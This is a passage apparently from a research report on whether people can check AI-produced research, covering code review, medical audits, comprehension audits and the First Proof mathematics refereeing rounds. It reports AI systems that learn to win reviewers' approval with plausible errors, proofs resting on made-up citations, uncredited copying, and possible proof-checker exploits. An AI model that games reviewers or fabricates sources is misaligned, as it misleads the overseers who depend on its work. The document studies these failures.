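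The flawed set-up does resemble one situation that worries researchers. On a hard-to-supervise task, a rater may have every relevant document and still be unable to tell which answer is right, and so reward whichever one sounds right. Giving the model longer passages wouldn't fix that. But the experiment's percentages can't be expected to apply to such tasks.

### What happens with stronger models

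Wen and colleagues compared a model before and after training, without changing its size. A direct test of scaling would give the same reviewers wrong answers to the same questions from weaker and stronger models, and count how many they accepted from each. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) ran a partial version of this test in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They compared 32 models from OpenAI, Meta and the BigScience project, released between 2020 and 2023, on sums, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as rearranging a schedule. They sorted the answers into correct, wrong and avoidant, which meant a refusal, an evasion or text that didn't answer the question.

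Larger models were right more often, as were models that developers had adjusted to follow instructions. But the adjusted models also avoided far fewer questions, and often gave wrong answers instead. Among replies that weren't correct, the share that was wrong rather than avoidant also grew with scale. When an early model answered a hard question with gibberish, people could easily tell that the answer was useless, but GPT-4 almost always gave a plausible answer.

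In a separate study, participants who were mostly not experts judged whether the models' answers were correct. They were reliable only on easy sums and a fairly wide range of anagrams, which are quick to check. They could tell that other questions were hard, but they still judged many wrong answers to them to be correct. Asking only easy questions would not prevent errors either, because the models still got some of those wrong.

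The paper shows that larger and better-adjusted models gave people more plausible wrong answers. But it reports these participants' mistakes by question difficulty, not model size, so it does not show that a given reviewer catches a smaller share of a stronger model's errors, which the argument about scaling depends on. The models are also several generations old, and the comparison left out systems that use tools or reason at length before answering.

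### Five reasons to expect worse

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors should be harder to spot in AI-written research than in human-written research. They argue for these reasons without measuring them, but other studies have measured parts of four of them.

**Optimisation pressure.** Human researchers also write to please referees, but training shapes a model to win approval much more thoroughly, so its remaining errors should be concentrated where reviewers don't look. Wen and colleagues measured this effect in their experiment, subject to the doubts already described. They didn't compare the model's errors with human researchers' errors, so the claim that AI research is worse in this respect remains a prediction.

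Reviewers look first for the kinds of mistakes people make, so they may miss unfamiliar ones made by AI. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI agent that designs an evaluation to test whether a model is secretly pursuing its own aims, and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py". A model that sees the file name can tell that it is being tested. The mistake is easy to fix, but a reviewer might not think to look for it because a human researcher would be unlikely to make it.

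*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) shows that different tasks are hard for people and for models. On the candidate questions for a new test, individual people were right 76% of the time in mathematics and algorithms and 84% of the time on questions about images. On the questions that made the final version, the 18 models scored 98% and 83% in those areas. Across 19 narrower categories, people's and models' accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so models tended to do worse where people did better. Counting objects in pictures was easy for people but was one of the models' weakest categories.

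The comparison of test scores supports the claim that a model can almost always get difficult deductions right and still miscount the objects in a picture. A reviewer who counts the objects can easily catch that error. But a reviewer with limited time might check the deduction and skip the counting, because people rarely get counting wrong. The scores can't show whether reviewers actually divide their attention this badly.

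AI models may make correlated errors, meaning that they tend to go wrong on the same items, because copies of one model share the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and different models learn from similar data. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026) found that models from different families gave the same correct answers and also the same wrong answers to the hardest questions. A doctor who asked a second model to confirm the first would have gained false confidence on those questions. But people who read the same textbooks share errors too, and the study does not establish that models share more of them. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about correlation when developers combine many studies into one verdict on a model's safety.

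AI agents can produce more research than people have time to read, and hurried reviewers miss more errors. There is good evidence from software that output has grown and review has become less thorough, but not that this has led to the extra errors one would expect.

Future alignment research might produce a way to control very capable AI that people cannot follow, because it rests on concepts no human has or on patterns in more data than anyone could examine. This is a prediction, but mathematics already has machine-made proofs that people struggle to read. A proof checker can confirm many of those proofs, whereas no such program exists for safety arguments.

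For these reasons, Bowkis and colleagues conclude that AI research that passes human review could contain more errors than human research that passes the same review. Whether it does also depends on how many errors the AI systems make before review.

### Who still reads the code

The largest records of people reviewing AI work come from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026, through 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they take effect). In June 2025 the company's technology chief asked engineers to double their output within a year using AI. By the end of the study, the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

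The number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and the share they commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. AI reviewers took on much of the remaining reviewing, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

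Reverts, in which developers undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of pull requests, and there was no clear rise in bug fixes soon after AI-written changes. He and his colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss many defects and do not show how hard the code will be to maintain. These measures may not have worsened because the AI's code was better than the code it replaced, because the AI reviewers caught what people no longer looked for, or because human comments had never prevented many reverts. Some of the damage may also take longer to appear than the study lasted. The company could not tell from its count of completed changes that people were checking less.

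Human review seems to have become less thorough more because of the amount of work than because reviewers particularly trust machines. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments after the target was announced, and took about 20% longer to go from a person's first review to completion.

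Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests in public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Much of that share is due to which projects use AI agents. In projects with both AI-written and human-written pull requests, 29% of the AI-written ones and 35% of the human-written ones had no review. The paper's counts imply that a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones.

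In those shared projects, 26% of human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as a command to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. A person can give such an instruction after reading the change carefully or without reading it at all. Duma and colleagues counted the remaining comments as human review, including ones that said only "thanks" or "looks good to me", so even the 30% is a high estimate of how much people checked.

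In the open-source AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, human review comments per line fell between early 2024 and mid-2026 to 36% of their earlier rate on changes with traceable AI use, and to 46% on other changes. Some of the other changes probably involved AI that left no trace. But the similar decline again suggests that reviewers are short of time for all code, not only code written with AI.

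None of these studies planted bugs and counted how many of them reviewers found, so the false acceptance rates for code in this section come from ten students judging short programs. We can't infer from those rates what an experienced engineer would miss in a system she knows well.

### Data analysis and medicine

In data analysis, one experiment found a large benefit from a workflow that includes people, though it didn't isolate how much the people contributed. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had an AI system carry out social-science studies from the choice of question to the written conclusions. The main comparison covered 200 runs, using four datasets. In half of the runs, AI agents did everything. In the other half, fixed code prepared the data and calculated the statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method for separating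 cause from coincidence, and the final publication. Three experts assessed each run.

The experts found critical failures in 72% of the fully automated runs and 16% of the runs with fixed code and human approvals. The gap was widest, 88% against 16%, on population registers from Qing-dynasty China, a subject that probably made up very little of the model's training data. A further 80 runs suggest that the fixed code and the approvals each helped. But the study used one model and did not examine how the people giving approvals worked, how long they took or how often they were wrong. Even with both safeguards, 35% of runs lacked a credible method for establishing cause and effect, which was the hardest criterion for the system to meet and probably the one that requires the most judgement.

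In *READY or Not* (2026), Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence, and a rule determined which verdicts to accept and which to send to a clinician.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. Meeting a target of 76% reliability required clinicians to review 39.2% of cases for GPT-5.4 and 29.6% for Sonnet 5. A system is easier to check when its confidence is lower on the cases it gets wrong, because reviewers can look at fewer cases and focus on those that need review. Mistakes made with high confidence still never reach the clinician. The framework takes a model of human oversight as an input, so the percentages describe how many cases to send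 to clinicians, not how many errors clinicians catch.

### Relying on the machine too much

Researchers call it over-reliance when people accept a machine's advice despite having reason to doubt it. For example, participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues recognised that a question was hard but did not become more willing to reject the answer. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people evaluating language models' answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. These cues are somewhat useful for judging human writing, because padding an essay with references takes effort, but a language model can easily supply them whether or not the content is true.

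Making people more sceptical can help them catch errors, but it can also lead them to replace correct answers with wrong ones. Suppose an AI system is right on 90 of 100 cases. A reviewer catches 5 of its 10 errors but also doubts 18 of its correct answers. She replaces all 23 with her own answers, which are right 70% of the time. She ends up with 72 correct answers from the system and about 16 of her own, or about 88 in all. That is fewer than the 90 she would have had by accepting every answer, even though she caught half of the errors.

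*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, the kind most like checking.

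This suggests that people add less to an AI system's decisions once the system is better at the task than they are. Checking may still be worthwhile, because a reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy might stop a rare disaster. The experiments also predate current systems, and in most of them people worked with the AI to reach a joint answer rather than deciding whether to approve its answer.

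Relying on AI may also erode the skills people need to check it. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI were worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding bugs, and on average they were not significantly faster. If this holds outside the experiments, the capability gap can widen as AI improves and people's skills decline.

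### Testing whether staff understand

Companies that can't easily measure which errors their staff miss could at least test whether the staff understand what they approve. Bodkin and colleagues propose doing this with comprehension audits, which resemble oral exams. Independent auditors choose a piece of AI research and development, such as an experiment or a change to the company's training methods, and study it in advance. They then call in the people responsible at short notice for a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes. The staff may use AI to find and display their work, but they must explain it themselves.

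Together, the staff must show that they thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and why they made their choices. They need only good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. They don't have to explain the AI model's inner workings, since nobody in the industry can. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the staff have filled the gap in their understanding. The grade is for what they understood when they approved the work, so studying just before the audit should not help.

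Auditing everything would be impractical, so the scheme relies on sampling. If a share r of contributions would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − r)^n. A 99% chance takes 17 audits if a quarter of contributions would fail, and 90 if one in twenty would. The formula assumes that failures are independent, and it counts only those the auditors recognise. If fluent answers fool auditors half the time, a true failure rate of 10% looks like 5%, and the audits needed for a 90% chance of finding one rise from 22 to 45. Where failures are rare, auditors would have to choose suspicious cases instead of random ones.

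An audit of this sort should expose an engineer who approves four thousand lines of code because the tests passed. Expecting an audit might also make her check more carefully. Bodkin and colleagues point to a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. If a company's AI began to produce designs that none of its staff could explain, the audits would give the company a reason to stop, whereas today it might see those designs as a sign of progress.

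But people can understand a piece of work and still be wrong about it. Nineteenth-century physicists could have explained the aether fluently, though it does not exist. Under the proposed grading rules, auditors should mention errors of scientific judgement, but these errors do not fail an audit. An error that survived training because it looks right to reviewers will probably look right to the staff and the auditors too. Well-disguised sabotage comes with an innocent explanation that the team can give in good faith. A hidden aim would be in the model's inner workings, which are also exempt.

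No leading AI company has yet tried the scheme. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of at least 22 audits over three months, which would take auditors about 1,000 hours and the company's staff about 150, not counting the time needed to prepare the auditors. They acknowledge that if the pilot found no gaps in the staff's understanding, it could not show whether there were none or the audits had missed them.

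## Mathematicians refereeing AI proofs by hand

In 2026, a group of mathematicians graded proofs by AI systems the way mathematicians have always checked one another's, by reading them. Their project, First Proof, ran three rounds that year, each with ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but whose solutions they had not yet published. Proofs are a good test of human checking because mathematicians agree on what makes a proof correct, even when they struggle to tell whether a particular one is. From the second round on, the organisers published the AI solutions with the referees' reports, so anyone can see what the referees objected to.

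### February: problems without referees

In *First Proof* (2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posted ten questions with known proofs of about five pages or less. They kept their own answers encrypted for about a week and invited anyone to try the questions. They set no formal grading scheme. They thought human experts would have to judge each answer, because a theorem may have several proofs and a false statement several counterexamples. Mathematicians discussed the attempts on a message board.

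OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems on 14 February. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), published six days later, gave at least five of them a high chance of being correct. OpenAI had initially believed that its proof for problem 2 was likely correct too, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. The post does not describe the mistake. Problem 2 comes from representation theory and asks whether one fixed function works for every member of an infinite family. James R. Lee, a researcher at the company, listed problems 4 and 6, but not problem 2, as coming from fields familiar to many of the team. The same group of capable mathematicians can face a much larger capability gap on one problem than on another.

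Checking was also harder than the organisers had expected. They found some solutions nearly impossible to vet, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, and in some cases could not easily tell how much of the work mathematicians had done. When the organisers tried AI systems on the ten problems, they got confidently worded proofs for all of them, but only two were correct.

In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University, one of the organisers, describes how a reader might react to an AI error: "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!" Mathematicians reading a colleague's proof can usually assume that an author who uses the vocabulary correctly understands the subject. They can't assume this of an AI system, so they have to check steps they would normally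 take on trust.

### June: thirty referees and 39 solutions

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, for which the organisers set up a foundation, ran every AI system themselves and recruited referees. Mathematicians contributed ten problems, each with a solution of at most eight pages that another expert had refereed. Every AI system had 24 hours and one attempt at each problem, with no human help. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro worked from a single prompt. The other three systems were harnesses, programs that call AI models many times to divide up a problem and check the work. They were ProofCouncil, from a team based mainly at ETH Zürich and Aarhus University; the Moonshot Harness, from UCLA; and Momus, from Princeton. ProofCouncil produced nothing for problem 6 because of errors in its connection to OpenAI's models, which left 39 solutions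 to grade.

The organisers found three specialists for each problem, 30 in all, who met at Harvard for two days. The solutions had random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, so the referees did not know which system had written each one. Two or three referees reported on each solution and each chose one of four verdicts. The editors then settled on a single verdict per solution.

| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions given this verdict by the editors |
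|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any disagreements are about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct, or poor writing or citation | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that takes significant work to repair | 3 |
| Reject | No clear way to rescue the strategy | 19 |

Some referees were unsure how to tell minor revisions from major ones, so the editors told them to treat a gap as minor if they felt so sure a specialist could fix it that nobody would need to review the correction. The editors also ruled that a comprehensible, correct solution had to be rated minor revisions or better, however bad its writing or citations.

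Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, meaning one given either of the top two verdicts. ProofCouncil produced passing solutions to six problems, ChatGPT and the UCLA harness to five each, and Momus to one. The organisers think ProofCouncil would plausibly have passed on problem 6 too, which is presumably why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives its score as six or seven. Nature described the round as the first test to combine research-level problems, questions absent from the training data, and formal grading by mathematicians.

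A passing solution did not always settle the problem. Problem 3 asked for which probabilities p a certain inequality about weighted coin tosses always holds, and nobody knows the full answer. The human authors had proved the inequality for every p up to 10^−46. ProofCouncil proved it for 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for another family of fractions that appeared to be new. It also gave counterexamples for every p strictly between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2, but missed the connection to a known conjecture on which the human authors' result depends. All three referees recommended minor revisions because the mathematics was correct and partly new.

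Unlike readers of a new theorem, the referees already had a human solution to each problem, and their reports compare the AI solutions with it. On problems 1 and 8, Momus tried to prove the opposite of the known answer, so the referees could not have mistaken its solutions for correct ones.

### How often the referees disagreed

The editors' summaries make the referees' recommendations clear for 24 of the 39 solutions. The referees agreed on 22 of these and split on two. For the other 15, the summaries give the editors' decision and some of the referees' comments but not every recommendation, so the referees may have split on some of those too.

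The two referees of ProofCouncil's solution to problem 1, a question in computability theory, agreed that the proof was correct but differed over how much the writing mattered. One found it hard to follow in places and asked for minor revisions. The other rated it essentially flawless, even though a description of the strategy halfway through was "at best misleading". The proof did not rely on that description.

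The referees' disagreement over ProofCouncil's solution to problem 8, in tropical geometry, was more serious. The proof depended on a fact that ProofCouncil presented as known, citing two works, but one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true, but agreed that it was not in the literature and would take substantial work to prove. They spent a long time on the gap and came up with some ideas for filling it. They all accepted that the proof was incomplete, but debated whether the solution needed major revisions or deserved rejection. The editors rejected it.

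In both cases, no referee accepted a proof that another thought invalid. This is encouraging, but some of the agreement came from the design. The rule about correct solutions confined disputes over style to the top two verdicts. The referees were supposed to make their own judgements, but they met in person and could ask one another to clarify mathematical points. Nearly half of the solutions were rejected, so referees who rejected often would have agreed fairly often by chance. Agreement coefficients are designed to correct for this.

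Referees who agree can also miss the same error. Nobody can calculate their false acceptance rate from this round, because the organisers planted no errors. The human solutions establish the right answers, but not whether a different proof of the same answer is valid. The round is therefore good evidence that specialists can agree on whether an AI proof is valid, but weaker evidence that they are right.

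### Two false citations

No system solved Problem 4, in which Larry Guth of MIT asked for a proof about maps from one four-dimensional box to another. The proof had to show that if such a map covers the second box and never enlarges the area of a surface, then the side lengths of the boxes must satisfy certain inequalities. One referee said that ChatGPT's solution "trivially deduces the desired theorem from the one it hallucinated". The solution quotes a theorem that is essentially equivalent to the problem and attributes it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth, but that paper contains no such statement.

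All three referees noticed that the theorem was missing from the cited paper. The proof depended on this one citation, which gave a paper and a proposition number, so even a reader who could not solve the problem could have checked it. Specialists would have been suspicious even earlier, since Guth was unlikely to pose a challenge whose answer he had already published.

ChatGPT's error on problem 5 is harder to spot. The problem describes a curve that is fixed at both ends and constantly disturbed by random noise, with an extra push wherever its height is zero. The task was to prove or disprove that this process has at most one invariant measure, or statistical equilibrium. If the curve's starting shape is drawn at random from an invariant measure, its shape has the same probability distribution at every later time.

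ChatGPT correctly showed that an equilibrium exists. To show that there is only one, it cited a result about the resolvent, which averages over time where the process is likely to be after a given start. According to the solution, this average is absolutely continuous with respect to the known equilibrium for every starting shape, meaning that any set of shapes with zero probability under the equilibrium also has zero probability under the average. But the cited result holds only for almost every starting shape, so it may not hold for a set of starting shapes that has zero probability under the equilibrium.

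The exceptions matter because there could be a second equilibrium among them. Suppose a fly moves at random in one of two rooms with no door between them. An equilibrium for a fly in the first room gives the second room zero probability. A statement that holds for almost every starting point, as measured by that equilibrium, could be false everywhere in the second room, where the fly would have another equilibrium. A result about almost every starting point therefore cannot rule out a second equilibrium, which the proof was meant to do.

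ChatGPT had called the stronger property the "key point" of the argument, so the false citation replaced the hardest step. All three referees recommended rejection, although the editors quote only one of them on the citation. Abouzaid and colleagues think a non-expert would find the error subtle. Looking up the cited result would reveal the error only to a reader who noticed the word "almost" and understood what depended on it.

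Asking whether ChatGPT's claim was plausible would not have helped much either, because the claim may well be true and the hard part was proving it. ProofCouncil solved the same problem with a new approach that impressed the referees, and all three rated its solution essentially flawless. That solution uses a careful estimate of the extra push to prove a closely related absolute-continuity property.

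### Detail in the wrong places

Solutions to several other problems contained false or irrelevant citations. For problem 3, ChatGPT relied on two lemmas that do not appear in the works it cited. Even a slightly weaker version of one of them would imply a form of an open conjecture. The UCLA harness based its solution to the same problem on a lemma that the referees disproved with a counterexample. On problem 10, Momus made up a definition and cited a paper written before mathematicians had defined the concept in that generality.

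The referees repeatedly remarked that AI solutions covered the routine parts in great detail and rushed the hardest steps. ChatGPT's solution to problem 8 was generally clear, but it spent a long time on easy material and covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments. The UCLA harness's correct solution to problem 9 included an explanation that (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1. The extra detail gave referees more to read before they reached the step that mattered.

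Correct solutions could also be tiring to check. One referee found the UCLA harness's solution to problem 6 essentially flawless technically, but so unmotivated that it was quite difficult to follow line by line. ChatGPT's solution to the same problem used the general strategy of the human proof "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out", as another referee put it. None of the solutions to problems 2 and 7 included a figure, though mathematicians in those fields rely on figures to see whether a construction works.

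Some of the faults were in attribution rather than correctness. Problem 2 varied a theorem about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had recently published. Three systems solved it by adapting his argument, and two of them did not cite his paper. ProofCouncil followed the paper line by line in places and even kept its labels. The organisers say they would have flagged a human author for plagiarism. One referee, apparently Schwartz, noticed that the UCLA harness had cited other papers on the subject and found it "pretty shocking that mine is not". A proof checker such as Lean would not catch this. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research* that formal checking does not establish whether a result is new or whether the formal statement matches the intended problem, so experts have to judge both.

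### October: a penalty for wrong proofs

The third round tested five systems on ten new problems. First Proof (2026) again brought 30 reviewers together for two days, and they scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. The organisers introduced negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correctness scale ran from −1 to 1. A solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5, and declining to answer scored zero.

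Under ordinary marking, a system has no reason to hold back a doubtful proof. Let p be the probability that a proof is correct, and suppose a correct proof earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing. Submitting then never lowers the expected score, so the system should submit everything and leave the sorting to the referees. If a wrong proof instead costs c points, the expected score is

p − (1 − p)c,

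which is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of one point, the system should submit only proofs that are more likely right than wrong.

A similar calculation applies to the people who read the proofs. Suppose that the time spent reading a proof is worth k, whether or not the proof is correct, and that a correct proof is worth V. Reading is worthwhile on average only if p is greater than k/V. The system's threshold matches the readers' threshold when c = k/(V − k), so this penalty accounts for the readers' time. If that time is worth a tenth as much as a correct proof, the right penalty is one ninth of a point, and if it is worth half as much, the right penalty is a full point. The penalty should be higher if referees sometimes accept wrong proofs and those do harm.

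The penalty helps only if the system can estimate roughly how likely it is to be right. Anthropic's entry, a set of proof-writing instructions called Siege running on Claude Opus 5.5, was the only one to withhold any answers, doing so on five problems.

| System | Underlying models | Solutions submitted | Correct | Solutions read per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
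| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 | 1.4 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 3 | 1.7 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 10 | 0 | none correct |

MerLean produced four correct solutions and Siege three, but the referees also had to read six unsuccessful solutions from MerLean and only two from Siege. A count of correct answers doesn't reflect that extra reading. If every correct solution earned a full point and every other submission lost one, Siege would score 1 and MerLean −2. This is only an illustration, because the actual scores could fall anywhere on the scale.

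Humanize, the only entry built on an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), was the worst case for the referees. All ten of its solutions contained major errors, and a referee had to read each solution to find them. ProofCouncil got nine of ten right, but a third of its solutions received negative average scores for exposition. The reviewers judged the citations adequate in seven of ProofCouncil's solutions and in only four of GPT-6 Astra's.

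These scores cannot be combined or directly compared with June's. The problems were different, and the human solutions could be up to twelve pages long instead of eight. June's four verdicts do not convert into numbers between −1 and 1, and systems were not penalized for wrong proofs in June.

### Checking the unit-distance disproof

In May 2026, between the first two rounds, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row, one unit apart, give n − 1 such pairs, and a suitably scaled square grid gives somewhat more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement gives many more than the grid. More precisely, for any ε greater than zero, the number of pairs should stay below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. Disproving this means showing that, for some fixed ε greater than zero, arrangements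 of arbitrarily many points exceed that limit.

Such a claim covers infinitely many arrangements, so nobody can confirm it by drawing one and counting. A reader has to follow the argument, which uses algebraic number theory to answer a question in geometry, so a specialist in only one of those fields may not be able to vouch for all of it. Unlike the First Proof referees, the readers had no human solution to compare it with. The twenty-byte seeds of the NIST curves were far easier to check, because Valsorda only had to run a program and compare the results.

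OpenAI had the proof checked first by an AI grader, then by its own staff, and finally by nine outside mathematicians. This order saves the time of the outside mathematicians, who are the scarcest readers. Suppose a model writes 100 candidate proofs, two of them correct, and the grader passes both of those and 5% of the rest. The staff then read about seven proofs instead of 100, and the mathematicians read only those the staff pass. But any wrong proof that reaches the mathematicians has already passed two checks, so its mistakes are likely to be hard to find. Nine readers with different specialisms have a better chance of finding them than nine with the same training.

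The First Proof rounds give a rough estimate of how long this kind of reading takes. In June, 30 referees spent two days on 39 solutions, or about one and a half referee-days each. In October they spent the same time on 45 solutions, or about one and a third referee-days each. Neither figure includes the editors' work or the time needed for repairs. On one of June's problems, a referee thought an expert would need two days to a week to rewrite ProofCouncil's solution properly, even though its approach was correct.

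Writing the proofs costs much less than checking them. GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions in October cost $36 in computing, or $3.60 each. If we assume a referee's day is worth $800, reading one solution cost about $1,070, roughly 300 times the cost of writing one with GPT-6 Astra. ProofCouncil's solutions cost $1,888, or about $189 each, and wasted less of the referees' time. Spending more on computing does not always save referees time, though. In June, according to Scientific American, some harnesses cost almost $1,000 to run on a problem and still got it wrong.

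A famous result takes more expert time to check. If each of the nine outside mathematicians spent one to five working days on the unit-distance proof, checking it took 9 to 45 expert-days, or roughly 6 to 30 times the June figure. Mathematicians can spend that much time on a conjecture that had stood for eighty years, but not on every result that AI systems now produce.

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them for errors in less than 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Those are only the errors found within a day, so they are weak evidence of how many remain. At First Proof's rate, refereeing all 722 would take about 1,000 referee-days, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work for 30 specialists. At the rate assumed for the unit-distance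 proof, it would take at least 6,500 expert-days, close to thirty years of one person's work.

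## Proofs checked by computer that people cannot follow

A proof checker such as Lean can spare referees most of the work of reading a proof. It accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, so it hardly matters whether the proof came from a first-year student or an AI system that outperforms every mathematician. People still have to decide whether the formal theorem is the one they wanted, and they may learn nothing from the proof except that the theorem is true.

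### What the program checks and what a person reads

To use a proof checker, someone writes the theorem in a formal language, with an exact definition for every term. The proof is a chain of steps that leads to the theorem from axioms (the starting assumptions) and earlier theorems. Authors rarely write out every step. In the proof checker Lean, they write short commands, which other parts of the software expand into the full chain. A small program called the kernel then checks each step and rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules. Bugs in the software that expands the commands don't do much harm, because the kernel should reject any bad steps they produce.

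Lean's website gives a short example, the theorem that every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factor. A reader can skip the nine lines of proof but has to check the definition of a prime and the statement of the theorem. The definition makes n prime if n is greater than 1 and no number strictly between 1 and n divides it. The statement is that for every n greater than 1, some prime divides n.

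She can't skip the definition. Suppose it left out the condition that a prime must be greater than 1. Then 1 would count as prime, because no numbers lie strictly between 1 and 1, and the theorem would be trivially true, because 1 divides everything. The line stating the theorem would look the same, and the kernel would accept a trivial proof.

Some mistakes make a theorem impossible to prove rather than too easy. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem stating that a^n + b^n never equals c^n when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. No proof of it would pass, and anyone who tried to write one would discover the mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is harder to notice because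 a proof can still pass.

Until recently, translating a research proof into Lean took people a great deal of work. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) recounts that in 2021 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean users to check a complicated new proof, and that *Nature* reported their success. AI systems can now do much of the translation. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives mathematicians instructions for verifying their own papers. Following them requires only a subscription to a leading AI model.

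### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The hypothesis is that every point where the function equals zero, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, is a complex number with real part 1/2. If true, it gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can differ from its expected value.

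On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean code, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks is probably more than people have ever written. There was no paper. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the code had no comments and that a four-page note sketched the mathematics only in fragments. Alpöge and Claude had also drafted a prose version, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he chose not to publish it. A referee who read twenty pages every working day would need about fifty years to finish it. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument himself.

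By the next day, volunteers had finished enough checks to announce the result. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof. The Mathlib Initiative and the nonprofit that develops Lean both endorsed the statement. It goes through four questions that Buzzard had set out nine days earlier for anyone who hears that a computer has checked a proof.

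The volunteers first checked whether the formal statement was right. It fits on a line or two and was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported its formalisation more than a year before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted the wording to make a particular proof work. Experts in Lean and number theory had also vetted the statement.

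Dozens of people then confirmed that the code compiled. Compiling the library's 175,187 files took real work and carried some risk, because Lean source files can run commands on the computer that compiles them. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at an earlier proof of 13 million lines, he put the code in a sandbox, isolated from his own files, and ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

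The third question was whether the code proved Mathlib's statement or something else with the same name. Code that long could contain a weaker definition of the hypothesis. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file that used nothing from Alpöge's code, and two independent programs confirmed that his final theorem matched it.

Finally, the volunteers exported the proof as plain data, which cannot run commands, and gave it to several checkers written by different programmers. The MIT mathematician Sutherland (2026) logged the results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The export was 62 gigabytes. A checker called nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, in just over three. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Lean lets authors leave a gap in a proof by typing "sorry", or add an axiom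 that assumes what they want to prove, but either would have appeared in the list of axioms the proof used.

### Bugs in the checkers

An AI system could make millions of attempts at a proof, and a single bug in the proof checker's kernel might let it "prove" anything. Training that rewards accepted proofs would favour exploiting such a bug.

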